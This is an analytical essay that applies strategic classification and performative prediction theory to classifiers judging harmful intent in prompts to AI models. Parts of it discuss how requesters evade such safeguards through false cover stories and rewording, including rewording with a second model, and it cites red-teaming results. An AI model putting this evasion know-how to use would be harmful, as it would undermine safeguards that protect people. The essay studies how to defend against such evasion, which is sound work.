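# Strategic classification and performative prediction applied to classifiers that judge harmful intent from prompts

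## How request classifiers work and why requesters adapt to them

Strategic classification is the branch of machine learning theory about classifiers whose subjects change their own features to get a better decision. For example, some loan applicants learn what raises a bank's score and raise theirs without becoming more likely to repay. Performative prediction is more general and covers any model whose deployment changes the data it later receives, whatever the reason. Researchers developed both theories with spam, lending and school admissions in mind, but they also apply to a newer kind of system, the request-intent classifier, which judges whether a request to an AI model is likely to serve a harmful purpose. Such a classifier relies almost entirely on text, and the requester (the person or program that sends the text) chooses every word of it.

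### Where the judging happens

An AI company can catch a harmful request before the model answers, while it answers, or by training the model itself to refuse.

A prompt classifier judges a request before the assistant answers it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the technical report on an openly released classifier of this type, says the system may then allow, block, log, reroute or escalate the request. Because the classifier is separate from the assistant model, a company can update and recalibrate one without changing the other. But the classifier can't use anything that comes after the request, and sometimes it can't use the rest of the conversation either. The classifier GLiGuard processes each prompt independently, and *GLiGuard* (2026) lists as one difficulty prompts that look benign alone but are harmful in light of earlier messages.

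An output classifier receives the answer but not the request. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a system built at Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, that uses both input and output classifiers. Their output classifier produces a score at every token (a word or piece of a word), estimating from the text so far whether the full answer will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. The output classifier is well placed to judge content, meaning the help that a request would obtain, because it processes that help directly. However, it gives a paragraph of chemistry the same score regardless of who asked for it or why. Some answers make sense only alongside their questions, so Sharma and colleagues also trained the input classifier to block requests for such answers. Anthropic was still using classifiers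 of this family in 2026. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* mention bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses, for its biological weapons classifiers between April and September.

The model itself is also trained to refuse some requests. It has access to the conversation so far and any instructions from the business that deploys it. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe how the company wants Claude to weigh such requests. They concede that Claude typically cannot verify what people tell it about themselves or their intentions.

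A request classifier can't observe intent, because intent is a fact about what someone plans to do and the classifier receives only text. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, argue that harm often depends on the user's underlying goal rather than on surface form, and they train classifiers to write out that goal before giving a verdict. The stated goal is still an inference from the prompt. HaloGuard's developers generate a harmless twin for each harmful subcategory, keeping the topic and vocabulary and changing only the intent or framing. But a classifier can learn the difference between the twins only if it appears in the text, and a requester can imitate whatever appears there.

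### Books in the attic

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with the finding that the number of books in a household is closely correlated with a child's success at school. An admissions office could in theory make good use of that number. But books are fairly cheap, and parents who know that the number matters can buy many that nobody will read. The count then rises without any change in the child, and it stops predicting much. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone puts pressure on them for control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

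Buying the books is gaming, which means changing the classifier's input without changing the fact it should detect. Hardt and colleagues reserve the word for conduct that breaks no rule and involves no dishonesty, but for requests to an AI model it has to cover lies as well. The sentence "I teach chemistry at a secondary school" probably comes mostly from chemistry teachers when it has no effect on the model's answers, but other people have a reason to type it if it starts to get them answers the model would otherwise refuse to give.

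Hardt and colleagues model the situation as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury first publishes a classifier. Contestant, who knows the classifier, may then change his features, but doing so carries a manipulation cost. Jury tries to classify Contestant correctly according to his original features, while Contestant tries to maximize the value of being accepted minus the manipulation cost. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds knowing what it is.

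Contestant's best response is to do nothing if the rule already accepts him. If it rejects him, he makes the lowest-cost change that would get him accepted, but only if acceptance is worth more to him than that cost. Jury can predict these responses and choose the rule that does best after everyone has responded, which is the Stackelberg equilibrium. Suppose, with invented numbers, that children from homes with 100 books or more are the better students, and that any family would buy up to 40 books to win a place. A threshold of 100 would then admit children from every home that started with at least 60 books. Raising the threshold to 140 would admit exactly the better students, but many of their families would have to buy books they have no use for.

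Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping a classifier secret is a weak defence, since information about it leaks and outsiders can often learn the rule from its decisions. In practice, email providers do not publish their spam filters, and Sharma and colleagues withheld some details of their classifiers for security. Assuming a fully informed follower is therefore pessimistic, though less so when the follower can experiment easily.

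### From spam filters to performative prediction

The problem began with email, before it was called "strategic classification". Early spam filters worked well until spammers learned to add innocent words to their messages and break up the incriminating ones with punctuation. Developers adjusted the filters, and spammers moved on to other tricks. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out that methods for data that drift over time don't account for drift that is a response to the classifier. They modelled an adversary who incurs a penalty for each feature he changes and stops when the total penalty would exceed the gain from a successful deception. They noted that a spammer will not edit his email so much that it no longer helps sell the product. In their model, innocent senders never adapt. The game starts with a filter designed as if no one had altered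 the data, followed by the spammer's best response and then a filter designed against that response.

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, made the filter the leader and the sender the follower. Much earlier work had assumed the worst case, in which the adversary wants to hurt the filter as much as possible. Brückner and Scheffer objected that a fraudster wants profit, which is not simply the email provider's loss, so a worst-case defence can be too pessimistic. They also rejected models in which both sides move at once, because these assume the adversary knows nothing about the filter before acting, while a spammer can learn something about it by sending test messages.

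In a paper published in 2016, Hardt and colleagues broadened the set of subjects to include people whom the institution would like to accept. When a good student gets into a good college, for example, both players gain. They also defined the goal over the whole population of subjects, whereas Brückner and Scheffer had defined it over the training sample. Hardt and colleagues therefore had to show that a rule learned from examples would hold up beyond them.

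*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) dropped that paper's explicit cost function. It describes the effect of deployment with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that appears when the model with parameters θ is in use. The map does not model why people change, and it allows the outcome to change as well as the features. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower may default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case of this framework. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), the main difference is that performative prediction assumes the data shift smoothly as the model changes, while models of strategic classification start from what each agent wants. Developers had long retrained models repeatedly to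 keep up with changing data, and Perdomo and colleagues asked when this process would stabilize. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) extends this work by assuming that some part of the prediction target does not depend on the model.

### What carries over to requests

The parts of the theory have fairly natural counterparts in the new setting.

| Part of the theory | School admissions | Requests to an AI model |
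|---|---|---|
| Institution | Admissions office | Company that runs the model and its classifiers |
| Subject | Applicant's family | Requester |
| Features | Number of books at home | The text of the request |
| True label | Whether the child will do well | Whether the help would serve a harmful purpose |
| Manipulation cost | Price of the extra books | Effort, money, or a less useful answer |
| Reward | A place at the school | A full answer |

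Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, and modelled manipulation cost as the revenue a spammer loses by changing a message. Removing a link to malware is expensive because the link was the point of the message. Similarly, someone who deletes the dangerous part of a question gets an answer without that part. Wording here means everything in a request that can change while the help stays the same, including the stated reasons, and changing it may take a minute of typing. A classifier that responds mainly to content should therefore be harder to game than one that responds mainly to wording.

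Honest requesters adapt as well. A nurse whose question about overdoses is refused will probably rephrase it and mention her job. Requesters therefore resemble Hardt's applicants more than Dalvi's email senders, because only the spammers among those senders changed their messages.

The theory fits badly in three places. The first is its reliance on true labels, which are almost never available here. Hardt's Jury can learn from correctly labelled examples, and a bank eventually finds out who defaulted, but an AI company seldom learns what anyone did with an answer. Developers instead use a judgement about the text. Ferrao and colleagues selected 1,275 difficult prompts and had annotators infer the intent behind them from the prompt alone. Where more than one annotator judged the same prompt, their agreement on harmful versus safe was 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The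 new labels matched those of the source dataset for 72% of prompts. Ordinary traffic would presumably produce less disagreement, since these prompts were chosen for being hard. Some errors in such labels come from carelessness. *GLiGuard* gives the example of "wipe out the competition", which an existing dataset marks as harmful. Better annotation would remove those errors but would do little about a convincing lie, which misleads the annotator and the classifier in the same way.

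The Contestant in Hardt's model moves only once, but a requester who is refused can send a new version within seconds. Each refusal or answer teaches the requester a little about the rule, much as test messages do for Brückner and Scheffer's spammers. A model that has the whole conversation can at least use the earlier attempts, while a classifier that judges each prompt alone cannot. Askell and colleagues accept that Claude may stay more wary for the rest of an interaction after someone has announced a wish to hurt a relative, even if the person then claims to have been joking.

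The two errors also differ in how much harm they do, perhaps enormously. Hardt's Jury maximises the share of correct decisions, so it counts a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection equally. In the spam literature, Dalvi and colleagues gave each kind of error its own utility, and Brückner and Scheffer allowed a separate weight for every message, because losing legitimate mail can be critical for a provider while missed spam mainly adds to processing and storage bills. When the subject is biological weapons, by contrast, missing one malicious request may be far worse than refusing an honest one (a false positive). Askell and colleagues write that Claude should decline some tasks even if only one user in a thousand, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. If we simply compare expected harm and benefit, the one-in-a-million rule makes sense when a single misuse does more harm than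 about a million answers to honest users do good. Askell and colleagues also describe tasks that are fine even if most requesters intend harm, because the possible harm is low or the benefit to everyone else is high.

### A response as a policy

Ratios like these only make sense when there are many senders, as there normally are for a deployed model. When a curious person and a malicious one send the same words in the same context, the model can't answer the first and refuse the second. Askell and colleagues write that Claude's decisions about how to respond "are more like policies than individual choices", and they recommend imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message. If the message asks which common household chemicals make a dangerous gas together, most of the senders are probably curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Claude can say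 which products to keep apart. Claude should be more hesitant if the message demands detailed step-by-step instructions for making such gases, because that is more clearly a request for something harmful.

However, the thousand senders change once the policy is in force. Suppose 1,000 people a month send a question with a particular professional reason attached, and 10 of them are lying and mean harm. The company decides to answer. Word spreads, and 90 more malicious requesters, who used to phrase the question differently, start giving the same reason. The text is identical, but the malicious share has risen from 1% to about 9%. The imagined senders should therefore be a sample from the requests that arrive under the policy, which Perdomo and colleagues write as D(θ). Last month's traffic may be a poor guide to that distribution.

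Askell and colleagues account for part of this. They hold that unverified reasons can make a harmless reading more or less likely, and that someone who lies to get help bears at least part of the responsibility for what follows. They also warn that people will sometimes make false claims to obtain harmful help. They propose asking how bad the answer would be if the claim were untrue, and declining when it would be bad enough, even if this particular person is honest. This puts less weight on the stated reason, which is easy to fake, and more on what the person is asking for. A doctor who truthfully gives her profession and asks for something dangerous enough will then get the same refusal as an impostor.

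## What theory says about a classifier that is published and then gamed

Strategic classification supports Askell and colleagues' preference for content over stated reasons, but on different grounds. If subjects can change a feature without effort or penalty, then under certain conditions a published classifier does no better using that feature than ignoring it.

### The game in symbols

Let x be a subject's original features and h(x) the true label, which is 1 if the subject deserves acceptance and −1 if not. In the model of Hardt and colleagues, Jury publishes a classifier f, which assigns 1 or −1 to every possible set of features. Contestant then moves from x to some y, possibly the same as x, which reduces his payoff by c(x, y) to f(y) − c(x, y). His best response, Δ(x), is the y that maximizes this payoff. Jury's payoff is the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x).

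Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so he gains 2 by going from rejected to accepted. He therefore moves only if f rejects him at his current position and he can reach an accepted y at a cost below 2. The 2 only sets the scale for costs. If families would buy up to 40 books to win a school place, then 40 books cost just under 2 on this scale.

Two assumptions in this set-up will matter for requests. Every subject faces the same cost function, and every subject wants acceptance equally.

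### Why a threshold is enough

Hardt and colleagues get their main positive result for costs that they call separable. A cost is separable if it has the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

where c₂(y) depends only on where the subject ends up and c₁(x) only on where he started. (A side condition guarantees that staying put is free.) In the school example both functions are simply the price of the books on the shelf, so a family that goes from 50 books to 100 pays for 50 books. A family that gives books away pays nothing and gets nothing back, which is why the formula has a zero in it.

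The proof begins with an arbitrary classifier f. A subject who starts at x ends up accepted exactly when f accepts some y that costs less than 2 to reach from x. If the cost is separable, y meets that limit exactly when c₂(y) < c₁(x) + 2.

The easiest accepted y to reach is the one with the lowest c₂(y). It is the same for every subject, because a subject's starting point x subtracts the same amount, c₁(x), whichever y they move to. If m is that lowest value, the subjects who end up accepted are exactly those with c₁(x) > m − 2, so f affects who gets in only through m.

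So Jury can replace f with a simpler rule that accepts every y with c₂(y) of at least m. The lowest accepted value of c₂ is still m, so the same subjects are accepted and Jury's payoff is unchanged. This works for any f, including the best one, so some threshold on c₂ is always as good as the best rule.

To see what happens to features that people can change without effort, suppose (with invented details) that an admissions office has noticed that good students tend to mention a love of reading. It accepts children with 120 books at home if they mention it and requires 140 books if they don't. Every family that needs to mention it will, so the office admits all children who started with 80 books or more, the same children it would have admitted with a plain threshold of 120. If the better students are those who started with at least 100 books, the office should set the threshold at 140 for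 everyone and ignore whether they mention reading, even though the correlation in the old data was real.

Jury can easily find the right threshold by searching over a single number. She takes a set of labelled examples, works out how many subjects she would misjudge at each candidate threshold once they had all responded to it, and picks the threshold with the fewest mistakes. This works even when the true classifier h is too complex to learn efficiently, because Jury never has to learn h.

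Hardt and colleagues show that Jury can come close to the best payoff that any published rule could achieve, but that payoff may be poor. If deserving and undeserving subjects start with the same c₁, every rule will accept both or reject both.

### When costs are not separable

The result partly extends to other costs. Suppose two bookshops have different price lists, and each family uses whichever is cheaper for the books it needs. The cost is then the minimum of two separable costs, and Jury can do as well as possible by requiring a child to pass two thresholds. With k price lists she needs k thresholds, and the running time of Hardt and colleagues' algorithm grows exponentially with k. Any cost function on a finite population is the minimum of some number of separable ones, but that number may be enormous.

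For general costs, they prove that finding the best rule to within a small margin is NP-hard. No algorithm can therefore do it quickly in every case unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The result holds even when the true label of every member of the population is known and the cost is a metric, meaning that it is the same in both directions and a detour never lowers it.

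The proof uses a metric in which any two different points are either 1.5 or 2.5 apart. Being accepted is worth a move of 1.5 but not one of 2.5, so each subject has a fixed set of neighbouring points that he can usefully move to. If Jury accepts one point, she also lets in the subjects at all its neighbours, some of whom she wants and some of whom she doesn't, so she can't decide about each point separately. Hardt and colleagues arrange the points so that Jury can do better than rejecting everyone only if a given logical formula has a solution, and deciding whether it has one is a standard hard problem.

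This rules out a fast general method for finding a nearly perfect rule under any metric cost. It doesn't rule out fast methods for particular costs, or ones that accept a fixed error of, say, one percentage point, since the margin in the theorem shrinks as the population grows. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that starting with some rule and improving it one decision at a time can also fail. Even finding a rule that no single changed decision would improve is PLS-hard, which puts it among the hardest local search problems, for which no fast general method is known. Patching a request classifier one bad decision at a time is roughly this kind of search, though real costs may be much easier to handle than the networks in these proofs.

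### Rewording a request and asking for less

Which of these results applies to requests depends on what counts as the manipulation cost. If it is the effort of rewriting a message, it behaves roughly like a distance, because turning one message into a similar one takes a short edit in either direction. But in the spam example of Hardt and colleagues, the cost is the usefulness a message loses when it is changed, as when the spammer removes his link to malware.

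If g(x) is how useful message x would be to the spammer once delivered, the cost of changing x to y is max{0, g(x) − g(y)}. (Hardt and colleagues print the two terms in reverse order, but the costs in their spam experiment follow this version, in which removing links has a cost.) This cost is separable, with −g as both c₁ and c₂, so a threshold on c₂ is a ceiling on g. The best filter delivers messages that would be of little use to a spammer and blocks the rest. Its decision does not depend on features the spammer can change without making the message less useful, such as the number of words.

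For a request to an AI model, g is how useful the full answer would be to someone who means harm. Rewording the request may leave g unchanged, while asking for less lowers it. If usefulness is all the sender loses by changing the request, the best published rule limits how much dangerous help a request can obtain and ignores wording, just as the love of reading was ignored in the earlier example.

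*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) is a set of test prompts arranged in groups. Each group keeps the underlying task, its type and its area of harm the same and varies only whether the intent is framed as benign, ambiguous or malicious. A model should answer the benign version in full, limit its help with the ambiguous one, and refuse or redirect when a request would directly support harm. Varying only the framing is a sensible way to test whether a model notices intent, but gaming is also easiest when only the framing differs. A model that behaved perfectly on such a test would give full help to any malicious requester who sent the benign version.

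A ceiling on content avoids this, but it treats everyone who wants the same help alike. To tell honest requesters from malicious ones, a company has to use something besides the content. If all it has is the wording, it is again relying on a feature that requesters can change effortlessly.

### Gaming and real change

The two ways of changing a request also have different consequences. Hardt's Jury judges subjects by their original features, so it counts accepting a malicious requester who asks for less as a mistake. The company probably wouldn't, because someone who wanted instructions for making a poisonous gas and learned only which cleaning products to keep apart has not gained much.

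Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish gaming from improvement, in which the true label changes for the better along with the prediction. They measure the improvement a classifier encourages as the average true label after everyone has responded to it minus the average before. The classifier encourages improvement if this difference is positive and gaming otherwise.

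Their main example is a company that filters job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source software. Applicants find out and contribute more. If writing open-source code makes people better engineers, the company has encouraged them to improve. But good engineers may simply enjoy contributing, in which case the company learns nothing from the extra contributions and nobody becomes a better engineer. Past data on contributions and skill could look the same in both cases.

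A sender who falsely claims to be a chemistry teacher is gaming the classifier in this sense, because the claim doesn't change his purpose. Asking for less doesn't change his purpose either, but it can change whether the help would serve that purpose, which is the true label for a request-intent classifier. A rule about content can therefore reduce harm without changing anyone's intentions.

A classifier can encourage improvement without using features that cause the outcome. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which the classifier relies entirely on an effect of the true quality, but changing the cause and the effect together is easier than changing the effect alone. A vocabulary test might work like this for children who find it easier to read novels than to memorise lists of words. The reasons people state in prompts don't meet this condition, because claiming to be a teacher is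 far easier than becoming one.

"Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise" proves that designing classifiers which encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out which variables cause which. Any dependable method for designing them could also be used to identify causes, which observational data alone generally can't do. A company's logs might show that requests mentioning a safety officer almost never come from malicious people, but they would not show what happens once mentioning a safety officer gets people better answers. The same difficulty applies to cost functions that are supposed to rise with real improvement. To be sure that a narrower request is safer, a company has to know which parts of an answer make harm possible. That is a hard question about chemistry or computer security, but experts can work on it without guessing what anyone intends.

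### A thousand requests for the same help

This example uses invented numbers to show how much a company can gain and lose by filtering requests on their wording. The company receives 1,000 requests for the same help with a computer security question, 950 honest and 50 malicious. Attack vocabulary, meaning words common in descriptions of attacks, appears in 95 of the honest requests (10%) and 45 of the malicious ones (90%). Serving a malicious request does 10 units of harm, and refusing an honest one does 1.

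| Rule and response | Malicious requests served | Honest requests refused | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 50 | 0 | 500 |
| Refuse attack vocabulary; nobody adapts | 5 | 95 | 145 |
| Refuse attack vocabulary; all malicious requesters reword | 50 | 95 | 595 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 950 | 950 |

The filter performs well on the original data, cutting the loss from 500 to 145. Only about a third of the requests it refuses (45 of 140) are malicious, but that is enough to justify the refusals because serving a malicious request is ten times as bad as refusing an honest one. If every malicious requester who used attack vocabulary rewords his request, however, the company serves all 50 malicious requests and still refuses 95 honest ones. The loss rises to 595, which is worse than having no filter. Attack vocabulary is then a sign of an honest request, because only honest requesters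 still use it.

The filter is worth having if at least 10 of the 45 keep their original wording or give up. Each person who doesn't reword reduces the company's loss by 10, so if a share s of the 45 don't reword, the loss is 595 − 450s. This is below 500 only if s is greater than 95/450, or about 21%.

The break-even point depends heavily on the stakes. If serving a malicious request loses 5 instead of 10, the filter beats having no filter only if more than 42% of the 45 fail to reword. At a loss of 19, the figure falls to 11%. Above 19, refusing everything is better than having no filter, so the filter has to beat refusing everything. At a loss of 100, refusing everything still loses 950, and the filter does better only if more than 92% of the 45 fail to reword. A filter on wording is therefore most useful when the stakes are moderate. For the most dangerous help, almost any successful rewording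 makes refusing everything the better policy, as long as the company is willing to turn away many honest people.

The table assumes that the 95 honest requesters accept their refusals without rewording their requests. If half of them reword and get answers, the filter needs to stop only about 11% of the 45 malicious requesters, not counting the trouble the filter causes honest requesters.

### What rewording costs

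Rewording a prompt takes some skill and time, may produce a worse answer, and may get the requester banned if it fails. The filter in the example is worth having only if these drawbacks outweigh the value of the answer for more than a fifth of the malicious requesters it would otherwise catch.

The best evidence that getting past safeguards takes substantial skill and time comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose staff test companies' safeguards by trying to get past them. They have succeeded with every system tested, but AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records a 40-fold rise in the expert time needed to do so for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's announcement of the findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.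 A casual requester might well give up after several hours, and most lack an expert's skill.

But those hours are the time it takes to find a method, and one person can find a method that many others use. Hardt's model has no such sharing, as each subject has to make his own effort. The figure also covers safeguards as a whole, in an area that companies defend with special care. It doesn't measure the time needed to get past a filter that reacts mainly to alarming words, which is probably much shorter.

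People can also now get help with gaming a classifier by asking a language model how to improve their chances. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) starts from this observation and compares the models' advice with the theory's best responses in five settings, including loans, hiring and law school admissions. A language model can change the tone of a paragraph more easily than it can improve a loan application, so anyone with access to a second model may already need almost no skill to reword a prompt.

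Rewording a prompt to get past the classifier may also worsen the answer, which would make rewording resemble asking for less help. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that getting past safeguards reduced performance by an average of 33.1% in the weakest Claude model they tested but only 7.7% in the strongest. A requester who gives a false reason in ordinary language presumably loses less than either figure. If the loss keeps shrinking as models improve, it will be smallest for the models whose help is most dangerous.

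Requesters also risk a ban. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. Account holders filed about 52,000 appeals, of which about 1,700 succeeded. These bans cover every kind of violation, including breaches of the commercial terms and use from unsupported regions, so the number banned for seeking harmful help must be smaller, perhaps much smaller. A ban punishes only the attempts that the company notices, so a requester whose rewording fools the classifier on the first try runs little immediate risk. A requester who is banned may be able to open another account.

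Bans give the company some control over the manipulation cost, which Hardt's Jury has to take as given. Anagnostides and colleagues study a version of the game in which Jury can set the costs through sanctions and audits. Finding a stable outcome is PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium in an arbitrary two-player game, for which no fast general method is known. This result is about the worst case, and a company can ban people without finding a stable outcome. But it suggests that choosing penalties and a classifier together is no simpler than choosing the classifier alone.

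Together, these obstacles would probably stop some careless or half-hearted requesters, and in the example stopping 10 out of 45 is enough. They look much less adequate against people who badly want the answer, who are also likely to do the most damage with it.

### When honest and malicious requesters face different costs

So far the cost of rewording has been the same for everyone. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) drop this assumption in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*. They divide the subjects into a low-cost group and a high-cost group, and require Jury to use one rule for both. Hardt's positive result then fails, even if the costs are separable and the same standard of merit applies to both groups. Jury can no longer infer a subject's original features from the ones she sees, because the inference depends on his group.

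The admissions example shows why. Suppose again that the better students are those who start with at least 100 books, that rich families would buy up to 40 books and that poor families would buy up to 10. A threshold of 140 sorts the rich correctly, and a threshold of 110 sorts the poor correctly. At 125, the school admits rich children who started with 85 books and rejects poor children who started with 114. Hu and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. However Jury weighs the two kinds of error, her best threshold lies between the thresholds that are right for each group, and her only mistakes are wrongly accepting people from the low-cost group and wrongly rejecting people from the high-cost group.

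A difference in how much people value acceptance has the same effect as a difference in how much effort rewording takes. Someone who values an answer twice as much behaves like someone who needs half the effort to reword a prompt.

Filters on wording work poorly if malicious requesters can reword their prompts more easily than honest ones. Suppose 40 of the 45 malicious requesters with attack vocabulary reword, because they expected a refusal and had prepared for it. Only 19 of the 95 honest ones do, since most don't know which word caused the refusal. The company then serves 45 malicious requests and refuses 76 honest ones, for a loss of 526, which is again worse than no filter.

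The opposite case, where honest requesters can reword more easily, is much better. Suppose 76 of them reword, since they only have to describe their real situation, while 30 of the malicious requesters give up because they can't think of a convincing story. The loss falls to 219, leaving out the effort of rewording. Hu and colleagues' result doesn't apply here because they assume that anyone good enough to be accepted in the group that can adapt more easily would also be good enough in the other group. If everyone who can reword easily is honest and everyone who finds it hard is malicious, the effort required can in principle separate them perfectly. Economists call this kind of effort a signal, and it works only if it is easier for the people who deserve to be believed.

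Differences in motivation also affect how hard it is to compute a good rule. In *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2020) let subjects differ in how much they value acceptance. Some may even prefer rejection, like workers without paid leave who did not want to qualify for a COVID-19 test. With separable costs, the number of examples needed to learn a good rule stays small regardless of these preferences. As in Hardt's theorem, "good" means close to the best available, so this result doesn't contradict Hu and colleagues.

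Sundaram and colleagues find a fast method for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. It works if every subject who should be rejected wants acceptance more than any subject who should be accepted, and if a given change takes the same effort from any starting point. The problem is NP-hard when preferences are arbitrary. Requests don't fully meet the first condition. Many malicious requesters surely want an answer more than the average curious student does, but a nurse with a patient in front of her may want an answer about overdoses more than anyone.

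In most cases, malicious requesters probably find it easier than honest ones to word a prompt so that it gets past the classifier. They know they need a cover story, and they can reuse one that worked for somebody else. Honest requesters don't have to invent anything, but that advantage is small when a plausible story takes a minute to make up.

Unlike a sentence in the prompt, a check outside the text can burden malicious users more than honest ones. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a process in which some users photograph a government-issued identity document and may still lose their accounts afterwards for repeated violations. An honest user gives up a few minutes and some privacy, while a malicious user has to attach his real name to his requests or get hold of someone else's document, and can't return after a ban just by using a new email address. Verifying who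 is asking still doesn't establish what they want the answer for.

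## What theory says about retraining on requests that have adapted

So far the company has chosen one rule and kept it. In practice, developers periodically retrain a classifier on recent traffic, which already reflects how people responded to the previous version. Hardt's Jury anticipates that response before publishing a rule, whereas a company that relies on retraining reacts to it afterwards. Much of the work on performative prediction studies what happens when this retraining is repeated.

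### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues define the performative risk of a model with parameters θ as its average loss on D(θ), the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data points z drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of the model on the data point z. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that the stable model produces, so that retraining on those data gives the same model back. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that stability is much easier to check than optimality. A company can check stability with data from one deployment, but to check optimality it has to know what data every other model would have produced.

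Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two can differ. The coin has a feature X, which is either 1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and its loss is the squared error. The coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is how strongly the forecast shifts the outcome towards itself.

When μ and ε are both 0.2 and a coin has X = 1, ordinary training on data from before any forecast was published gives θ = μ = 0.2 and a forecast of 70% heads. After that forecast is published, the coin lands heads 74% of the time. Retraining raises θ to 0.24, then to 0.248, and eventually to the stable model at θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where the forecast and the true frequency are both 75%. The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.33. It forecasts 83% when the true frequency is only 77%, but its average loss is slightly lower (0.183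 against 0.188) because a forecast further from 50% makes the coin more predictable.

In strategic classification, the performative optimum is the Stackelberg equilibrium. A stable model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, in which each side responds best to what the other is doing.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β.

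The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The shift is measured by the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance data points have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The constant γ describes how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. When γ is high, the parameters that minimize the loss move less as the data shifts. The constant β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point or the parameters move by one unit.

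The proof compares two deployed models whose parameters are a distance r apart. Their data differ by at most εr, so at any given parameters the average slope of the loss differs by at most βεr. Retraining on each set of data gives two new models, each at the lowest point of the loss on its own data, where the slope is zero. On the first set of data, the slope at the second new model is therefore at most βεr. That slope grows by at least γ for every unit of distance from the first new model, so the two new models are at most (εβ/γ)r apart.

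Researchers usually write ρ for εβ/γ. If ρ is below 1, each round of retraining shrinks the distance between any two models to at most ρ times what it was, so repeated retraining leads to the same stable model from any starting point. In the coin example, the distance from 0.25 shrinks to a fifth each round, from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002.

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) shows that some problems do converge this slowly. When ρ is 0.5, it takes 7 rounds to reduce the distance to the stable model to a hundredth of its initial value. When ρ is 0.99, it can take 459 rounds, or about 38 years for a company that retrains every month.

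Retraining can fail if any of the conditions is missing. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which a model forecasts the chance of an event that happens only if the forecast is below one half. A forecast of 1 prevents the event, so retraining gives a forecast of 0. The event then happens, so retraining gives 1 again, and the cycle repeats forever. No stable forecast exists, although the optimal one is one half.

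In another of their examples, the data respond smoothly and arbitrarily weakly, but the loss is linear in θ. Retraining then jumps between the two ends of the permitted range, because a linear loss with even a slight slope has its minimum at one end.

### A stable model can be the worst one

Even when retraining converges, the result may be poor. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. A stable model is therefore close to optimal if the data change little when the model changes.

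*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows how little this can guarantee. In a simple version of its example, θ lies between −1 and 1, every data point is z = εθ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Both β and γ are 1, so retraining converges whenever ε is below 1. With ε = 0.75, each round multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ shrinks towards 0. But the performative risk is −θ²/4, which is highest at 0, so retraining approaches the worst model available. The bound still holds, but it only places the optimum within 1.5 of θ = 0, and every available model is already within 1. In this example, the same thing happens for any ε between 0.5 and the convergence threshold of 1.

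A company whose classifier has stopped changing from one retraining to the next therefore can't conclude that it is a good one.

### Just past the threshold

When ρ is above 1, a stable model still exists if the data change continuously with the model, the loss is convex and continuous, and the parameters stay within bounds. But Anagnostides and colleagues proved in January 2026 that finding one is PPAD-complete, even when ρ is barely above 1. This means it is as hard as finding an equilibrium in an arbitrary two-player game.

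How far ρ must exceed the threshold before hard cases appear depends on the accuracy required. With parameters between 0 and 1 and an accuracy of 0.001, the hard cases include some in which ρ is at most 1.07. These cases are otherwise simple, with a squared loss and data that shift in proportion to the parameters. A second result does not rely on any unproved assumption about complexity. If a method learns only by proposing a model and seeing what retraining would turn it into, the number of attempts it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

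Finding local optima in strategic classification is PLS-hard. The proof shows that a fast method for finding them would also quickly solve a well-known hard problem, which is to divide a network into two parts so that moving any single node would not increase the total weight of the links between the parts.

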